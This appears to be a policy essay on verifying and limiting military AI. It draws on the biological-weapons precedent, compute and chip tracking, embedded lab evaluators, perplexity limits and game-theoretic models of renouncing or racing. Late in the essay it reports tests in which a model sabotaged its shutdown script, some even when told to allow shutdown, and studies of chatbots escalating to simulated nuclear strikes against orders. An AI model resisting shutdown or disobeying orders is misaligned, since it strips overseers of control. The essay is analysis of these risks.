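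New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to a registered site, if the governments concerned agreed.

A large new data center usually takes a year or more to build, which gives other states time to notice it. But a government could turn an existing civilian data center over to its army with a single order, and the building would look the same from above.

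### Training runs

Several proposed agreements would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The table shows roughly how long a secret project would need to reach such a limit if each H100 performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

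| Limit on operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

The stricter the limit, the easier it is to break in secret. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could pass the lowest limit in a few days, before inspectors could arrive. Passing the highest limit would take 100,000 chips running for most of a year, and other states would have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large. But the highest limit allows far more powerful models. Newer chips would shorten these times.

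Inspectors could learn much more at a data center that its owner had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent ways to check how the chips there are being used. Three rely on equipment: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

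With the sensors, for example, a developer would declare what it had trained and hand over intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and check that the results matched. Power readings would show how much work the chips had done in total. If the declared training accounted for all of it, no capacity would be left over for a secret project.

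Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until research and testing have advanced substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The plan also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and adapting an existing model for military use can take far less computing.

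Limits on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing for about half the innovations behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He lists 28 possible measures, many of them aimed at people, since perhaps tens of thousands of researchers can advance the most capable models. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does; it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. But if AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might report it.

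### Finished models

Even a complete record of how a developer trained a model might not reveal whether an army would use it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two military command tools, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT. Both are based on versions of Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. An inspector at Meta would have correctly concluded that the company was training a civilian model.

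A country can also disguise a biological weapons program as peaceful work, but to build an arsenal it must eventually produce bombs or something else with no civilian use. An AI model that finds damaged buildings after an earthquake may need little change to find targets, and testing it would show only that it could do both.

A finished model is also a set of files. Once an army has suitable computers, it can copy a civilian model onto them within hours, and the original stays where inspectors last saw it. Other states might learn of the copy from a contract, a leak or a spy, but probably not by inspecting the model.

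### Weapons and the people who approve attacks

Outsiders can examine wrecked drones and watch how weapons behave in battle. With the owner's permission, inspectors could also read a weapon's software and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint still matched on a later visit, they would know that this weapon carried the approved software on both days, but not what the rest of the fleet carried or what the army would install the following week.

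Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may switch between attacking with human authorization and attacking on its own. A commander could break a promise to require authorization just by changing a setting, without new software. They also warn that AI often fails in surroundings unlike those where its developers tested it. A weapon that behaved well for inspectors on a European test range might choose different targets in a desert.

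Because software can change quickly, a clean inspection loses value over time. Suppose an inspection has lowered the estimated chance of a secret program to 17 percent, as in the earlier two-state example, where the state renounces if the estimate is below 25 percent. If a rival that is keeping its promise has a 2 percent chance each month of starting to cheat, the estimate rises back to 25 percent in about five months, so inspectors would have to return at least that often.

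A promise about hardware would last longer. If drones had no onboard computers powerful enough to choose targets, their owner would have to refit the whole fleet to break the promise, which could take months. But the drones would then depend on radio links that an enemy could jam, so armies at war have good reason to reject such a limit.

Rules requiring human approval of attacks are the hardest to check from outside. A rival can read an army's published orders and watch its exercises, and the army could volunteer records of who approved each attack and how long the decision took. Such records might show how little time an officer spent on each target, but not whether the officer really considered it, and the army could leave some attacks out. A government can also cancel the rule in minutes, most likely during a war, when no foreign inspector would be present. The 2024 American and Chinese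 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a promise of this kind.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine some of their work from within. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to slow down, and compared it to having supervisors work inside banks (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

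Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun its access to the company's internal AI tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

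METR soon had to work within that limit. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removal.

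The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this disagreement but had to take much of METR's case on trust.

OpenAI's program is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December and says the access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve,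 can examine a handful of models and their written reasoning. OpenAI decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. The staff may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it.

The ban on publishing matters because dangers can appear before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught several recent accidents, which began much earlier in development. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

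Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program but thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's promise.

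Gyges dismisses even the Anthropic arrangement because METR has few staff and social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. That goes too far, since METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's own risk assessment. But Gyges is right that METR's access lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic problem: AI companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Auditors therefore lack a clear standard like the treaty limits on missiles that arms inspectors check against.

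These evaluators mostly study how models behave and would see little of what an army does with them. Even Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike.

### A limit based on predicting text

When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI ability in November 2026, they also suggested a way to measure it. The measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is called perplexity, and it shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next, then

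perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. A limit could set the lowest perplexity a model may reach until its developer has shown that the safeguards are adequate.

The measure is attractive because it yields a single number and changes gradually as models improve. A week before the proposal, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). METR used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. An outside group could therefore detect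 a change of pace from one company's published figures, but it could not repeat the measurement without OpenAI's code and models.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

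The first and third objections are closely related. Reinforcement learning, which follows training on text prediction, can make a model much more capable at tasks such as programming without improving its predictions. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models by spending more on reinforcement learning. As for gaming, companies usually want good test scores, but this limit would reward bad ones, which are easier to produce.

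Kaplan's objections are strong against perplexity as the only limit, but less so against using it as an early warning alongside tests of what models can do, especially now that two competitors have published figures. Using perplexity this way would do little to restrain military AI, however. A model that recognizes vehicles in drone video may not predict text at all, and Maven helped choose targets with models that were already on the market.

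### Why a hostile state is different

Anthropic and OpenAI want customers, employees and legislators to trust them, so they invited their evaluators. They also operate in a country where staff can resign and speak to reporters, and where courts can order a company to hand over documents. An official who exposes a secret military program, by contrast, may go to prison, and foreign inspectors have no court to turn to if the army refuses them access.

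A military also has more to lose than a company does by disclosing information. Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because it might help competitors. An army that showed a rival how its targeting software worked might help that rival defeat it. It would also have reason to suspect that some inspectors were spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq had sweeping powers only because Iraq had just lost a war.

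Scher suggests that an agreement could include challenge inspections like the CWC's, perhaps with a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. But CWC members have never used challenge inspections, and inspectors would still need to know where to go. The Soviet biological program stayed hidden until a defector told the West what to look for. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs, since only chips and data centers leave much of a physical trace.

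Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival has a secret program at 40 percent. Its inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared sites, but half of all secret programs would be somewhere else. If the inspectors find nothing, the estimate falls only to about 27 percent, still above the 25 percent at which the state would renounce. Even sensors that caught every violation at the declared sites would lower the estimate only to exactly 25 percent.

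A state could try to convince its rivals by volunteering evidence, an approach called demonstrative verification. It might register its large data centers, let outsiders measure their power use, and publish the design of a drone that lacks the hardware to choose its own targets. Rivals could check some of this without entering a military laboratory, but they would still have to take the state's word for what its officers do with ordinary software on ordinary computers, where much of military AI already runs.

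## Whether the weapons precedent applies to AI

A state that cannot check how its rival's military uses AI has to decide whether it would be safe without the same technology. The United States faced this question about biological weapons in 1969 and decided that it would be safe without them. Some writers on AI think a state could also give up military AI unilaterally, some think that would be reckless, and others think the precedent fits only a few military uses of AI.

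### Stopping while a rival continues

On the most hopeful reading, the 1969 renunciation shows that states enter arms races by choice. Nixon's advisers did not count on Soviet restraint, and there is no sign that the secret Soviet program gave Moscow any leverage over the United States. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) is pessimistic about controlling AI but cites a 2019 study by Matthijs Maas, who drew on nuclear arms control to argue that states can manage, redirect or stop arms races in military AI.

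That history cannot show that a state would be safe without advanced AI. The argument that it would be safe depends on something else protecting it. James Fearon proposes nuclear weapons in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

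Fearon starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. A state whose AI gave it a far richer economy and far better drones would face the same problem against a nuclear-armed rival. It could escape the problem only if its AI made possible either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

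Fearon thinks a disarming first strike and an effective missile defense are both very unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Against a better missile defense, a state could use decoys, missiles that change course at random, or bombs smuggled in beforehand. Of his defenses for nuclear communications, keeping systems off outside networks and using printed random codes should hold up better than ordinary encryption, which a very capable AI might weaken.

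The argument has limits that Fearon mostly admits. Nuclear weapons protect a country from conquest but do much less to protect a distant ally or a disputed border. He thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. He opposes panic and reckless racing, but he does not advise governments to give up military AI.

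In another essay in the collection, Karl Mueller raises a harder problem, which is that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what it can do. If a government wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, Fearon's reasoning will not stop it from racing or attacking.

### Rivals that cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They think China favors international limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips and intends to cheat. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. Biopreparat supports their case even better, because it hid a banned program behind a civilian industry, and AI already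 has a civilian industry.

Dodge and Hochberg also think AI matters far more than any weapon states have given up. Governments use AI every day, whereas biological weapons sit in storage until a war. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's software to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people.

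The risk that rivals will cheat is a strong objection to a treaty but a weaker one to a renunciation like Nixon's, which did not depend on Soviet honesty. The case against stopping unilaterally therefore rests on the claim that going without AI would do great harm. Dodge and Hochberg assert this for AI as a whole but do not estimate the harm from giving up any particular system.

Their alternative also depends on controlling hardware, which they consider hopeless in a treaty. They describe restricted chips allegedly passing through Singapore under false papers, and at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. In their defense, export controls, unlike a treaty, do not need the rival's consent, and they can slow it down even if some chips get through. They expect the Western advantage in these supplies to last perhaps five to ten years with good enforcement,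 so at best their policy would delay the rival.

### Limits on particular uses

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes a middle position. It compares banning all military AI to banning all industrial technology from the wars of the late nineteenth century, which would have been hopeless, although governments did restrict some industrial products, such as exploding bullets and poison gas. James Lewis of CEPA, another Washington institute, goes further, arguing that AI is not a weapon, that calls for an international agreement on it are premature, and that governments should amend existing treaties such as the BWC to cover its dangerous uses.

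States have sometimes given up a narrow use of a weapon unilaterally. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. In 2022 the United States pledged not to test missiles that destroy satellites. According to Bidgood and Revill, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on such tests that year, and by 2025 Italy had proposed considering a binding version. Other countries can see the debris if someone breaks the pledge, which helps.

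One objection is that governments mostly give up weapons they don't need, so narrow limits may leave out the AI that matters. CNAS concedes much of this but cites poison gas, which most states have refrained from using despite its military value, partly because they fear retaliation in kind. CNAS also finds that complete bans last better than rules about when or how a weapon may be used. States abandoned limits on submarine and bomber attacks in wartime, while the ban on blinding lasers has held.

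A complete ban needs something that outsiders can observe, and software gives them very little to observe. CNAS therefore suggests that states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, however simple. Such a rule would be much easier to check but harder to accept, because armies would also lose the remotely piloted drones they now depend on.

### The eight-dimension comparison

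Dasdan rates AI against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is harder to control on most of them. The table shortens his ratings, leaves out the nuclear column and adds a reason to question each comparison.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | AI | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | Extreme, military and economic | It varies greatly between uses |
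| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military | Both at once | This partly counts economic value again |
| Separating civilian from military work | Possible to a limited degree | Impossible | Some hardware, such as armed drones, is separable |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons only | Difficult, though large data centers are partly visible | Biology may be no easier to check |
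| Reputation | Strong taboo | Prestige | Leading in AI brings prestige, but automated killing may not |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Nuclear weapons still deter conquest |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | High for leading models, lower for copies | A few leaders may find it easier to agree |
| Time available | Decades before a full treaty | Possibly less | A renunciation needs no treaty |

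Dasdan presents these ratings as his own judgment, and they cannot be proved, unlike his theorems, which he checked by computer. The ratings apply to "transformative" AI, meaning systems near or above human ability in general. A program that finds vehicles in drone video might get very different ratings. The three rows on economic value, motives and civilian work largely reflect one fact, that the same AI serves companies and armies, so they are not three independent obstacles.

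The ratings of older weapons were made with hindsight. Soviet leaders in 1971 would hardly have called the value of biological weapons limited. Dasdan also asks how easily states could agree on limits, whereas Nixon was deciding whether to act alone. Verification and the time needed for a treaty matter much less to a state that does not need its rival to comply.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

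The analogy is weakest on military usefulness, the factor that Cross and Carus weigh most heavily in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. Nixon's advisers could not find a clear use for lethal germs, but armies already rely on AI to choose targets and fly drones. A president who gave up that kind of AI would lose something commanders use every week.

Nuclear weapons can substitute for some of what AI does. If Fearon is right, they still prevent the worst outcome, but they cannot replace AI in other jobs, such as helping an infantry company find the enemy's guns.

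The United States kept its drug industry when it gave up germ weapons, and a state that renounced one military use of AI could likewise keep its AI companies. The state might sacrifice little, but it would also give rivals little reassurance, because the companies would preserve its means to resume that use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through different hardware. Companies might join for access to government contracts and foreign markets. Armies have less reason to cooperate, since looking civilian can protect a system from attack.

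The taboo on biological weapons grew out of very old prohibitions on poison. CNAS admits that such taboos are not always logical, since it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. AI as a whole carries no comparable stigma. If one develops, it is more likely to attach to a particular act, such as a machine choosing to kill a person, than to a technology that over a billion people use.

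Dasdan's table leaves out two points, one of which is the danger to the builder, though he discusses it elsewhere. Nixon warned that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". That warning may fit some AI better than it fitted the American biological arsenal.

The other missing point is how a state's program affects what its rivals believe. The American program gave Soviet officials an argument for their own, and stopping it did not remove that argument. Bidgood and Revill report that Sergei Rogov, who directed Moscow's institute for American studies, later said the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. A country that renounced AI targeting while its companies released better models every few months would be even harder to believe. AI progress is also far from the leveling-off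 that Bidgood and Revill consider favorable to unilateral steps.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, because states would know more about each other's progress. Miles Brundage answers in the same collection that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, but the rivalry that produces speed usually encourages secrecy.

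### Applying the two-state model

In the two-state model, a state does better to renounce a program, whatever its rival does, if the program's cost *c*, including accidents, exceeds both the advantage *v* of building alone and the damage *d* of going without. The table applies this condition to giving AI authority over nuclear launch and to using AI for targeting and drones. All the numbers are invented.

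| Case | *v* | *d* | *c* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | 1 | 1 | 5 | Renounce |
| Nuclear launch, if leaders fear a surprise attack | 7 | 7 | 5 | Build |
| The same, with missile submarines | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5 | Renounce |
| Targeting and drones | 5 | 8 | 2 | Build |
| The same, with nuclear weapons | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | Build |

The main drawback of automating the launch decision is the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The rival's automated system would also be dangerous, but automating the state's own launch decision would not make that system any less likely to fail. The danger from the rival's system is the same whatever the state chooses, so it does not count toward *d*.

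Some experiments suggest that the risk of a mistake is real. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. Both studies tested general chatbots that are now out of date, in invented scenarios, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a real launch system would fail, but they do give a government reason to demand strong evidence before trusting one.

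Renunciation would no longer be worthwhile if leaders expected a surprise attack to kill them before they could respond. In the second row, the assurance that retaliation would still follow adds 6 to both *v* and *d*. Submarines with human crews can provide most of this assurance if they survive an attack. In the third row, they remove 80 percent of the added value, but removing anything over a third would be enough to make renunciation worthwhile again. A state that wants its rivals to keep humans in charge should therefore avoid threatening their leaders or submarines.

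On these numbers, a state does better to build targeting systems and drones even if its rival stops. A substitute would have to remove more than three-quarters of *d* to reverse this. In the last row, nuclear weapons halve *v* and *d*, mainly by lowering the risk of conquest, and the state still builds.

The cost, *c*, could instead rise from 2 to above 4 if AI often struck the wrong people, killed its own side's troops or started battles that nobody had ordered. The nuclear-armed state would then do better without AI. A state without nuclear weapons would need *c* to exceed 8. If *c* were 6.5, that state should renounce AI only if it thought its rival was less than 50 percent likely to build it.

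Ukraine shows why governments at war are likely to estimate that *d* is very high. It made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to figures that Dasdan collected. By one account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range. Jamming gives both armies a reason to build drones that need no radio link, so an army may not be able to rely on jamming instead of having such drones itself. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could pursue and hit a target without human help once they had locked on to it.

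These numbers make targeting AI a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement could help both states. Dasdan does not assume that this holds during a war, when a limit on drones could favor one side. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it might lose more from such a limit. An agreement has better prospects in peacetime, if the states do not expect to fight soon.

### When the builder may lose control

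Some researchers think the most advanced AI would endanger the country that built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could escape control and even cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development while keeping current applications.

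Suppose that a program costs 3, and that *v* and *d* are both 20 because the first state to succeed gains an enormous lead. Each program has a 10 percent chance of producing a system that escapes control. If that happens, every state loses 200 and any lead is worth nothing.

If the rival renounces, building alone brings

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 − 3 = −5,

which is worse than 0. If the rival builds, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster whatever the state does. In the remaining 90 percent of cases, going without costs 20, while a second program brings its own 10 percent risk of losing 200. Counting only what the state's choice affects, going without costs 18 on average and building costs 21. The state should renounce in both cases, even though being left behind would hurt it as much as being first would help.

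At a 5 percent chance of losing control, the answer reverses and the state should build regardless of what its rival does. The threshold is a little over 8 percent, so a difference of a few percentage points can decide the policy. Dasdan notes that substantial minorities of AI researchers see a meaningful chance of extremely bad outcomes, but surveys of researchers cannot establish whether the actual risk is above or below the threshold. If racing makes developers careless, as Brundage argues, the race itself could raise the risk from 5 percent to 10 percent, and the program would no longer be worth having.

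Dodge and Hochberg cite tests from 2025 in which an OpenAI model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. The tests were artificial, and sabotaging a script falls far short of escaping human control. But Dodge and Hochberg themselves warn that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". That warning is hard to reconcile with their advice to build more powerful systems as quickly as possible, unless they think a rival is much more likely than America to lose control of its AI.

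The AI case differs from 1969 in a way that favors agreements. An accident at Sverdlovsk killed people in that city, and closing Fort Detrick's weapons work did not make Americans less safe. A state that renounced superintelligence would still face a 10 percent chance that its rival would cause a disaster. Renouncing could be its best choice and still leave it in danger, so it would badly want its rival to stop too.

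Scher and colleagues therefore make verification central to their plan. Shared fear could also reduce the need for inspections. If both governments believed that building advanced AI was likely to destroy them, neither would expect to gain by cheating, and each would mainly need to know that the other shared this belief. Soviet officials had no such reason to comply with the BWC. But a government that privately put the danger at 2 percent could sign the agreement and still think cheating was worth the risk.

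### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that does not want to race might instead threaten to wreck any rival project that comes close to dominance. Fujimoto and Benz describe one version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which borrows from nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, each state holds back from an aggressive bid for control of the most powerful AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers.

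The idea is somewhat persuasive because a rival has reason to act whether the project would succeed or go out of control. It also requires no treaty. A state that could reliably carry out the threat would have a substitute for its own superintelligence, since it could prevent the harm it feared from the other side's.

Sabotage would be hard to make reliable enough. With *v* and *d* at 20, *c* at 3 and no risk of losing control, it would have to stop more than 85 percent of projects to make renouncing the better choice whatever the rival did. The saboteur would have to find the project, recognize in time that it was close to success, and do lasting damage, even though developers can copy a model's files to another site in advance. Effective sabotage may also require advanced AI for hacking, so a state that relied on this threat might have to stay in much of the race.

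Mueller lists ways to protect a project, including hidden sites, spare facilities and stronger defenses. Each makes sabotage less likely to work, but hidden sites would also make rivals more suspicious. He points out that threats of retaliation are less credible when nobody can prove who carried out an attack. This helps a secret saboteur but undermines a stable balance, because an accidental fire could be mistaken for sabotage, or sabotage for an accident. After a nuclear attack, there would be much less doubt about what had happened and who was responsible.

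A missile strike on a data center could also start the war the policy was meant to prevent. Fearon's argument gives a nuclear-armed state a reason not to take that risk, since it could survive a rival's lead in AI without attacking. The threat of sabotage makes more sense against a system that might escape control, because nuclear weapons cannot deter an accident. China might not even want to stop an American project. Mueller thinks it could prefer to steal the results after letting the United States go first.

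### Who gains from talk of a race

Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly warned Soviet leaders about American genetic weapons to get funding for biology. AI experts could have similar motives, but his case does not show that they do.

Some advocates of racing would clearly benefit from it. Hochberg has founded and sold semiconductor companies, and his article with Dodge calls for policies that promote American and allied industry. AI companies can use Chinese competition to argue for government contracts and against regulation, as Google did in effect when it dropped its weapons pledge. CNAS warns that exaggerated beliefs about AI's military value could make governments unwilling to limit it. A company can encourage such beliefs without lying by repeating the frightening facts about a rival and leaving out the reassuring ones.

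There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Anthropic's leaders believe in a race with autocracies, yet they gave up Pentagon business over two limits and postponed their next model. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for help in slowing down the work that pays their salaries. Ukrainian officials who say they must stay ahead of Russian technology are under attack by Russia. People can have a financial interest in a race and still be right that it exists.

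Critics of racing have interests too. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research, which would bring work to people like themselves. The RAND project behind the essays by Kreps, Fearon and the others receives money from donors who also support research on the dangers of AI, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings. Dismissing arguments because of the speaker's interests would rule out nearly all of this debate.

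A better test is to track how claims about rivals change. If companies mention China mostly when legislators are considering subsidies or rules, and repeat the same warning after Chinese developers fall behind, that supports the suspicion. If they revise their estimates in both directions and tell investors the same things they tell legislators, that weakens it. The Soviet Politburo had no independent source for such comparisons. Legislators today can hear from competing companies, outside evaluators and foreign scientists, at least about civilian AI. For secret military systems, they depend much more on the agencies that want to build them.
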